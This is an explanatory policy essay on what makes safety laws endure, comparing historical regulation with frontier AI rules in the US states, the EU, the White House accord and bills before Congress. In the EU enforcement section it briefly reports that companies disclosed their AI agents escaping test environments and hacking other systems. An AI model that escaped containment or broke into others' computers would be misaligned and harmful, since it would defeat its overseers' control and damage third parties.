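A law can be precise without being complex, so the finding that complex laws have shorter lives doesn't necessarily count against precision. Those three words did more to protect the Clean Air Act than several pages of definitions might have. The EU AI Act is detailed but also long, so legislators had dozens of provisions to reopen once they had decided to amend it.

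Detailed laws also preserve mistakes. Congress accidentally relaxed a storage limit in the 1984 waste law, and the EPA could not tighten it. Precise wording can hurt a law's supporters too, as it did when the D.C. Circuit struck down the Clean Air Interstate Rule.

### Money and more than one enforcer

Funding an agency through fees on the firms it regulates protects it from a legislature that would rather cut the agency's budget than repeal the law it enforces. The evidence for this is thin, and most of it comes from agencies that had too few resources and did too little, namely New York City's consumer department and the EPA's waste programme before 1984. New York State's AI office is funded by fees, but it has not yet had to enforce anything.

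Money alone would not have kept aircraft safety law intact. The FAA had far more resources than New York City's consumer department, and Congress still pressed it to hand work to Boeing. Patashnik similarly found that strong administration does not guarantee that a reform will last, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government's summary of his case studies. In one of those cases, Congress repealed a 1988 expansion of public health insurance for older Americans after 16 months. Funding a regulator through fees also carries a risk, because the regulator may hesitate to close down a firm whose fees pay its staff.

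When a safety law has several enforcers, one can act if another will not. A second enforcer gives much better protection if the first has no power over it. China and the EU grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after its second crash, before the FAA did. California was a second enforcer for car emissions until 2025, but it depended on federal permission.

Having many enforcers does not by itself protect a law. The EU planned for authorities in 27 countries to enforce its AI Act, but many governments missed the deadline for naming theirs. Firms also have to follow several sets of rules, which gives them a credible argument for replacing them all with a single, weaker set.

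### Early investment by firms

Firms that have paid to comply with a law may want their competitors to pay too. The early Clean Air Act is the best example. Once most carmakers had fitted catalytic converters, Congress postponed the targets for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide but never abandoned them. The carmakers' investment probably helped preserve the targets, though falling costs and public support for clean air may have mattered as much.

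Carmakers had invested heavily in passive restraints by 1981 but still defended the repeal in court. Most planned to install detachable belts, which few customers wanted. A firm cannot recover money it has already spent, whether or not the rule survives, so it will defend the rule only if it expects to gain from it in future, for instance because its customers now want the product or its rivals are further behind.

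Firms also invest in compliance only if they think the law will last. The Grantome summary makes this point in general terms, and it fits Colorado, where Polis's doubts about the act gave companies a reason to wait.

Early investment can also lock in the wrong equipment, as it did with the automatic belts that many people left unbuckled.

### Review and sunset clauses

A review clause can keep a law from going out of date, as it has with the Clean Air Act's limits on fine soot. That clause works largely because anyone can sue the EPA when a review is late.

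A *sunset clause* ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) distinguishes it from a general sunset law, which requires regular reviews of many agencies. In Texas, for example, each agency assesses itself, a special commission's staff analyse its performance and costs, and the commission holds public hearings. Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* reports that sunset laws work best when expiry is a credible threat and renewal is a deliberate choice. Otherwise the expiry dates become symbolic. The study examines economic gains, so it doesn't show whether sunset laws made anyone safer.

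A credible threat of expiry mainly endangers a safety law. It works like a hammer provision in reverse, because the protection disappears if the legislature does nothing, so the law's opponents only have to block a vote. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and it let the ban expire in 2004. Kysar (2011) found that sunset clauses tend to give legislators neither the better information nor the greater flexibility that supporters claim. A review that leaves the law in force until legislators vote to change it offers much of the same benefit at far less risk, although it still gives opponents a regular opportunity to seek weaker rules.

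### When delay did limited harm

The American mandate for *positive train control* was postponed by five years but still reached its goal. Positive train control brakes a train automatically if the driver passes a stop signal or goes too fast. In September 2008, a commuter train driver in Los Angeles who had been texting ran a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Congress passed the mandate within weeks. It covered main lines that carry passengers or certain toxic chemicals and gave railways until the end of 2015 to comply.

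Most of the railways were not ready. They had to make the system work on one another's trains, find radio frequencies and put up thousands of antennas. The communications regulator stopped them from putting up the antennas for about a year. In 2010 the Federal Railroad Administration estimated that the mandate would cost about twenty times as much as its benefits were worth. In autumn 2015 several railways warned that they would stop carrying passengers and toxic chemicals on 1 January rather than break the law.

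Congress gave way that October and gave every railway three more years, but each had to submit a new schedule, report its progress and face fines if it fell behind. A railway could get up to two further years only if, by the end of 2018, it had installed all its equipment, secured its radio frequencies and started using or testing the system on part of its network. Only four railways had finished by then, and most of the others needed the extra time. On 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration announced that the system was operating on all 57,536 miles of track that required it.

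The delay was not harmless. At least eight people died between 2016 and 2018 in three crashes of the kind the system is designed to prevent:

- In June 2016 two freight trains collided head-on near Panhandle, Texas, killing three crew members.
- In December 2017 a passenger train near DuPont, Washington, took a 30 mph curve at about 78 mph and derailed, killing three people. The track had the equipment, but it was not yet working.
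- In February 2018 a passenger train in Cayce, South Carolina, ran into a parked freight train, killing two crew members. The signals were off so that workers could install train control.

Congress still had a reason to grant the extension. Few railways could have finished in 2015, and if the rest had stopped running passenger trains, many people would have driven instead, which is far more dangerous. But Congress could have required more protection in the meantime, such as a second crew member in the cab or extra warnings before sharp curves.

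By 2015 the railways had already spent billions of dollars on the required safety equipment, so finishing the installation was cheaper than it would have been at the start. The conditions for extending the deadline also mattered, because a regulator could check whether a railway had installed its radios, and a railway that had done nothing could not get the last two years of the extension. The EU's AI omnibus set no such conditions for its delay. Congress also made no exception for existing trains and track, whereas the EU largely exempts high-risk AI systems already on sale by the new deadline.

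## How today's frontier AI rules compare

In December 2026, five sets of rules applied, or would soon apply, to frontier AI: three American state laws, the EU's duties on general-purpose models, and a voluntary accord between the White House and six companies. Congress was also considering three bills. The state and EU laws place most of their duties directly on developers, so an agency cannot stall those duties just by failing to write rules. Enforcement is less secure, because under each law a single public body decides whether to seek a fine.

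| Rules | If the regulator does nothing | Who can enforce | Who pays for oversight | Who can change definitions without a new law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Duties apply, but nobody fines violators | Attorney general; employees, over retaliation | The state | Nobody |
| New York, amended RAISE Act | The same, from January 2027 | Attorney general, with a supervisory office | Large developers, through fees | Nobody, though the office can add reporting duties |
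| Illinois, 2026 act | Private auditors still check large developers, from 2028 | Attorney general | Developers pay the auditors | Probably nobody |
| EU, general-purpose models | Duties apply, but nobody fines violators | European Commission | The EU budget | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| White House accord | Companies decide whether to keep their promises | Nobody | The companies | The White House and the companies |

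### Three states, three attorneys general

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Like New York's amended act, it requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety plan, and to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), all frontier developers must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

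Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's fines, which reach $1 million per violation. The law has no equivalent of the citizen suits that forced the EPA to review its air standards, so nobody can make a reluctant attorney general act. The only employees who can sue are safety staff whom a developer has punished for reporting a catastrophic danger, and the court may award them legal fees. Once they show that the report contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. These suits protect employees who reveal a violation but don't penalise the violation itself.

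Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether California enforces SB 53. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office that receives them gives legislators only an anonymised summary each year, starting in January 2027. There are good security reasons for this. But if the number of reports fell, readers of the summary might not be able to tell whether models had become safer or companies had stopped reporting.

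California's office, like New York's, may accept a federal standard for reporting incidents in place of the state's own. This could become an enforcement shift, but a developer that chooses the federal standard and fails to meet it violates California law, even if the federal document is only guidance.

Illinois requires independent audits, which New York's legislators dropped from the RAISE Act before passing it. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, makes developers hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). These audits will happen even if state officials are inactive, and they will give auditors a reason to defend the law.

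But the developer hires the auditor, much as a French breast implant manufacturer hired the notified body that missed its fraud. Much of compliance also consists of following a plan the developer wrote, so an auditor could confirm that the developer had followed a weak plan.

Illinois's audits and safety plans become compulsory in January 2028, a year after its whistleblower protection starts, according to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Opponents therefore have nearly 18 months from the signing to weaken the audit requirement before any developer has to pay for an audit. Critics of Colorado's AI Act used a similar gap to get it replaced.

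The three laws partly back each other up. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, so developers can hardly avoid them. If one attorney general ignores a violation, another may be able to act on the same conduct under a similar law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that Illinois has the same scale of fines as New York, so the maximum for a first violation would total $3 million even if all three states acted. Congress could also override all three laws at once.

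Today's frontier AI rules may have survived so far partly because they require little. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, finds that the most ambitious state bills failed, while modest ones that match what the industry already does became law. Such laws can still be useful because they require companies to keep safety plans that they might quietly drop if the plans were voluntary.

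### The White House accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, with internal and external audits and scrutiny by company boards. It also says the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the message to companies as "police yourselves".

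The accord's main advantage is speed. The White House has given companies until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*. That is three months after the signing, whereas Illinois allowed 18 months.

Nobody can sue a company that misses the date, though, and a president can weaken or abandon the accord without asking Congress. SB 53 gives the accord a little indirect support, because it bars developers from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risks. A company could therefore be fined in California for lying about its audits, but it could avoid the fine by admitting that it had stopped doing them.

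The federal government also reviews some frontier models under a separate voluntary framework, which supports an executive order of 2 June. The framework is confidential, and in a letter of 9 September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked President Trump to publish it (ARI, 2026). Some details of how officials test a model for dangerous abilities probably should stay secret. But if the criteria are secret too, officials can relax them without outsiders noticing, which would be even harder to detect than drift.

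### How a computing threshold drifts

California and New York define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, used the same figure, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing, so models as capable as those covered today will eventually fall below the threshold.

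*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Halving every eight months is a 2.8-fold improvement each year. The time until an equivalent model falls outside the definition is the halving time multiplied by log<sub>2</sub>(C ÷ 10<sup>26</sup>), where C is the number of operations the original model needed. For a model that took 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, this is 8 × 2.32, or about 19 months.

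| Computing used to train today's model | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 5 months | 8 months | 14 months |
| 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 12 months | 19 months | 33 months |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 17 months | 27 months | 47 months |

The estimate comes from models released between 2012 and 2023. It measures how well they predict text, which is only a rough guide to whether a model can help with a cyberattack. Developers now also use AI to speed up their own research, so the first column may be more accurate than the second.

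Drift will probably make little difference to the biggest developers' newest models, which are likely to stay well above the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. The models that fall below it will be those developers' smaller ones and those of companies a year or two behind. SB 53 counts the original training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together, so a developer can't get under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. But when a developer trains a small model on a large model's outputs, the law apparently doesn't count the computing that went into the large one. The $500 million revenue threshold drifts the other way, because inflation and growth will push more companies above it.

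Whether this counts as erosion is debatable. Legislators wrote in SB 53 that the law should track the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it, so they partly intended older capabilities to drop out of its coverage. They also acknowledged that models behind the frontier might become dangerous and require further legislation. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon does not become safer because a newer model is better at it. Society may have stronger defences by then, but the threshold will fall behind whether or not anyone has built them.

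### Who may update the threshold

SB 53 requires a yearly review to prevent drift. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider whether companies can tell before training a model that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. These criteria are sensible, but they favour a simple numerical threshold over tests of what a model can do, because developers learn the results of those tests only after training.

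The department can only make recommendations, so the threshold stays at 10<sup>26</sup> unless legislators change it. The review could also reduce coverage of older capabilities. The department's task is to keep the definition at "the frontier", so it might reasonably recommend a higher threshold as the largest training runs grow. It must also follow any federal definition that is consistent with SB 53's purposes. New York's office, too, can only recommend a new threshold.

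The EU's AI Act lets the Commission change which models face heavier safety duties without new legislation. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses "systemic risk", which brings those duties. This threshold is a tenth of the American figure, so if the computation needed to reach a given level of capability halves every eight months, the Act covers that level for 27 months longer. The Commission can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, unless Parliament or the Council objects. It can also designate a model below the threshold if the model is capable enough.

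The Commission could also use the first of these powers to raise the threshold. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The EU's rules are therefore better protected against drift than California's, but more exposed to a regulator that wants to narrow them.

### The first tests of EU enforcement

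Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, which is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

The first test came when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models ("EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports", The Next Web, October 2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported, via Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

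Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover this kind of testing. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Legislators had a good reason for the exemption. Developers need to be free to find out how a model misbehaves before releasing it, and having to follow every rule during testing could discourage them from testing.

But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test stops being internal research once the agents break into other people's computers. The companies could reply that the real-world testing exception is meant for trials that a developer deliberately runs outside the laboratory, not for accidental escapes. The exemption also would not apply if the models involved were already on sale.

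A broad reading of the exemption would narrow the Act considerably without amending it. Developers often use their most capable models internally for months before releasing them, and the EU might then have little power over the models during that time. California's law is weaker in most respects, but it explicitly covers internal use. If the Commission pursues the cases, the courts will probably have to decide how broadly the exemption applies, which could take years. If the Commission drops them, outsiders may never learn whether it doubted its legal powers or gave in to political pressure.

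### Three bills in Congress

Three proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members. The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues, except for the row on inaction, which is an inference from it.

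| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Power to block, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Binding government standards and power to block |
| If the regulator does nothing | Release probably goes ahead | Release must wait | Release probably goes ahead, but people it harms can sue |
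| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive |
| Sponsors | Democrats | Democrats | Two Democrats and a Republican |

MONITOR comes closest to the automatic bans of the 1984 waste law. If officials are slow, the developer can't release its model, so it has a strong reason to submit good evidence and to want a regulator with enough staff. MONITOR also carries the same risk that Congress would cancel the requirement if a backlog held up a major product, as it did when Boeing could not certify the MAX 10 in time. The regulator would also be under pressure to approve models quickly, and a hurried approval could give a dangerous model official backing.

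The SAFE draft has the best substitute for an inactive regulator, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If an AI agent damaged a hospital's systems, the hospital could sue, and its insurer might too. Liability could give the law a defender like the insurers who fought for airbags. But liability works less well for the worst risks, because no company could pay for a disaster that killed a million people.

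The draft would also let CAISI, the government's AI standards centre, limit how fast a developer's AI capabilities grow and require human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in July 2027, they would start in January 2029, just as a new president took office. If training efficiency doubled every eight months, it would improve almost fivefold in those 18 months.

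The version of the FRONTIER Act that Trahan introduced in July with Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would have overridden state safeguards and given whistleblowers no route for reporting violations, according to ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. The revised bill, which Trahan summarized on 19 November, no longer overrides stronger state laws, but Obernolte is not formally a sponsor. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but a law they passed alone would be an obvious target the next time Republicans took control.

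Funding was another weakness of the July text. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the July bill with an earlier draft of federal AI legislation. The earlier draft authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, higher pay for technical experts and wider powers to charge fees. The July bill did little more than define the role of the official in charge. Unlike New York's fees, even the $100 million would have depended on Congress providing the money each year.

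### Flexible rules and fixed ones

Rapid change in AI is a strong argument for letting regulators revise the rules. In the example above, the equivalent of a covered model dropped below the threshold in 19 months, about as long as New York took between passing the RAISE Act and applying it. Tests also go out of date. If a statute required one particular test, developers would learn to train models that pass it, and the results might falsely reassure people. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, praised the July FRONTIER Act for not fixing a single testing method in law.

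A mistaken rule can do harm for as long as it lasts. The crash test that led carmakers to fit dangerously forceful airbags was in a standard set by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, so the agency could relax it without a vote in Congress. If the test had been in a statute, more children might have died before Congress changed it. Mistaken rules also gain supporters. Auditors, for example, might defend a useless test because they earn money from running it.

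The argument for fixed rules is that an official who can tighten a definition can usually loosen it too, and few people notice either change. For example, a vague word in the statute let New York City's consumer department exclude many hiring tools.

There is also less chance to repair a frontier AI law later. Congress restored parts of aircraft certification after two crashes showed what was wrong. A frontier AI law is meant to prevent far larger disasters, so it can't rely on one happening to bring back public attention.

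The state laws handle this trade-off badly. In California, only the legislature can change the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, so it goes out of date as the technology changes. But a developer can rewrite its own safety plan, even to weaken it, and has up to 30 days to publish the change.

A law can combine the two approaches by fixing the goal and letting the methods change. By Fathom's account, the July FRONTIER Act did this. It set one standard, the "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", and licensed competing organisations as verifiers to judge whether developers met it. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable. This would let tests improve quickly, but "adequate" is as vague as the "substantially" in New York City's law. If developers can choose their verifier, they will also be tempted to pick a lenient one, and a regulator may not find out until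 something goes wrong.

In September, ARI (2026) and other groups asked senators for a different combination: binding standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states may exceed but not weaken. Companies reasonably object that they might then face many different sets of rules, but the three existing state laws are similar enough that this has been a limited problem so far.

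A legislature could treat the computing threshold the same way. It could let an agency lower the threshold but reserve any increase for itself. It could also provide that if the agency missed its yearly review, the threshold would fall automatically at the published rate of improvement in training efficiency. A threshold that started at 10<sup>26</sup> and halved every eight months would reach 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> after two years, close to the EU's figure.

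This would cover more and more models, including many that years of use had shown to be harmless. The revenue test would spare small companies most of the work, but large ones could fairly complain. A rule that can only get stricter also prevents repairs like the one NHTSA made to the airbag test. The legislature could deal with both problems by letting the agency loosen the rule for a year or two when it has new evidence. The stricter version would then return automatically unless legislators voted to keep the change. Putting an expiry date on the exception would do far less damage than putting one on the law itself.
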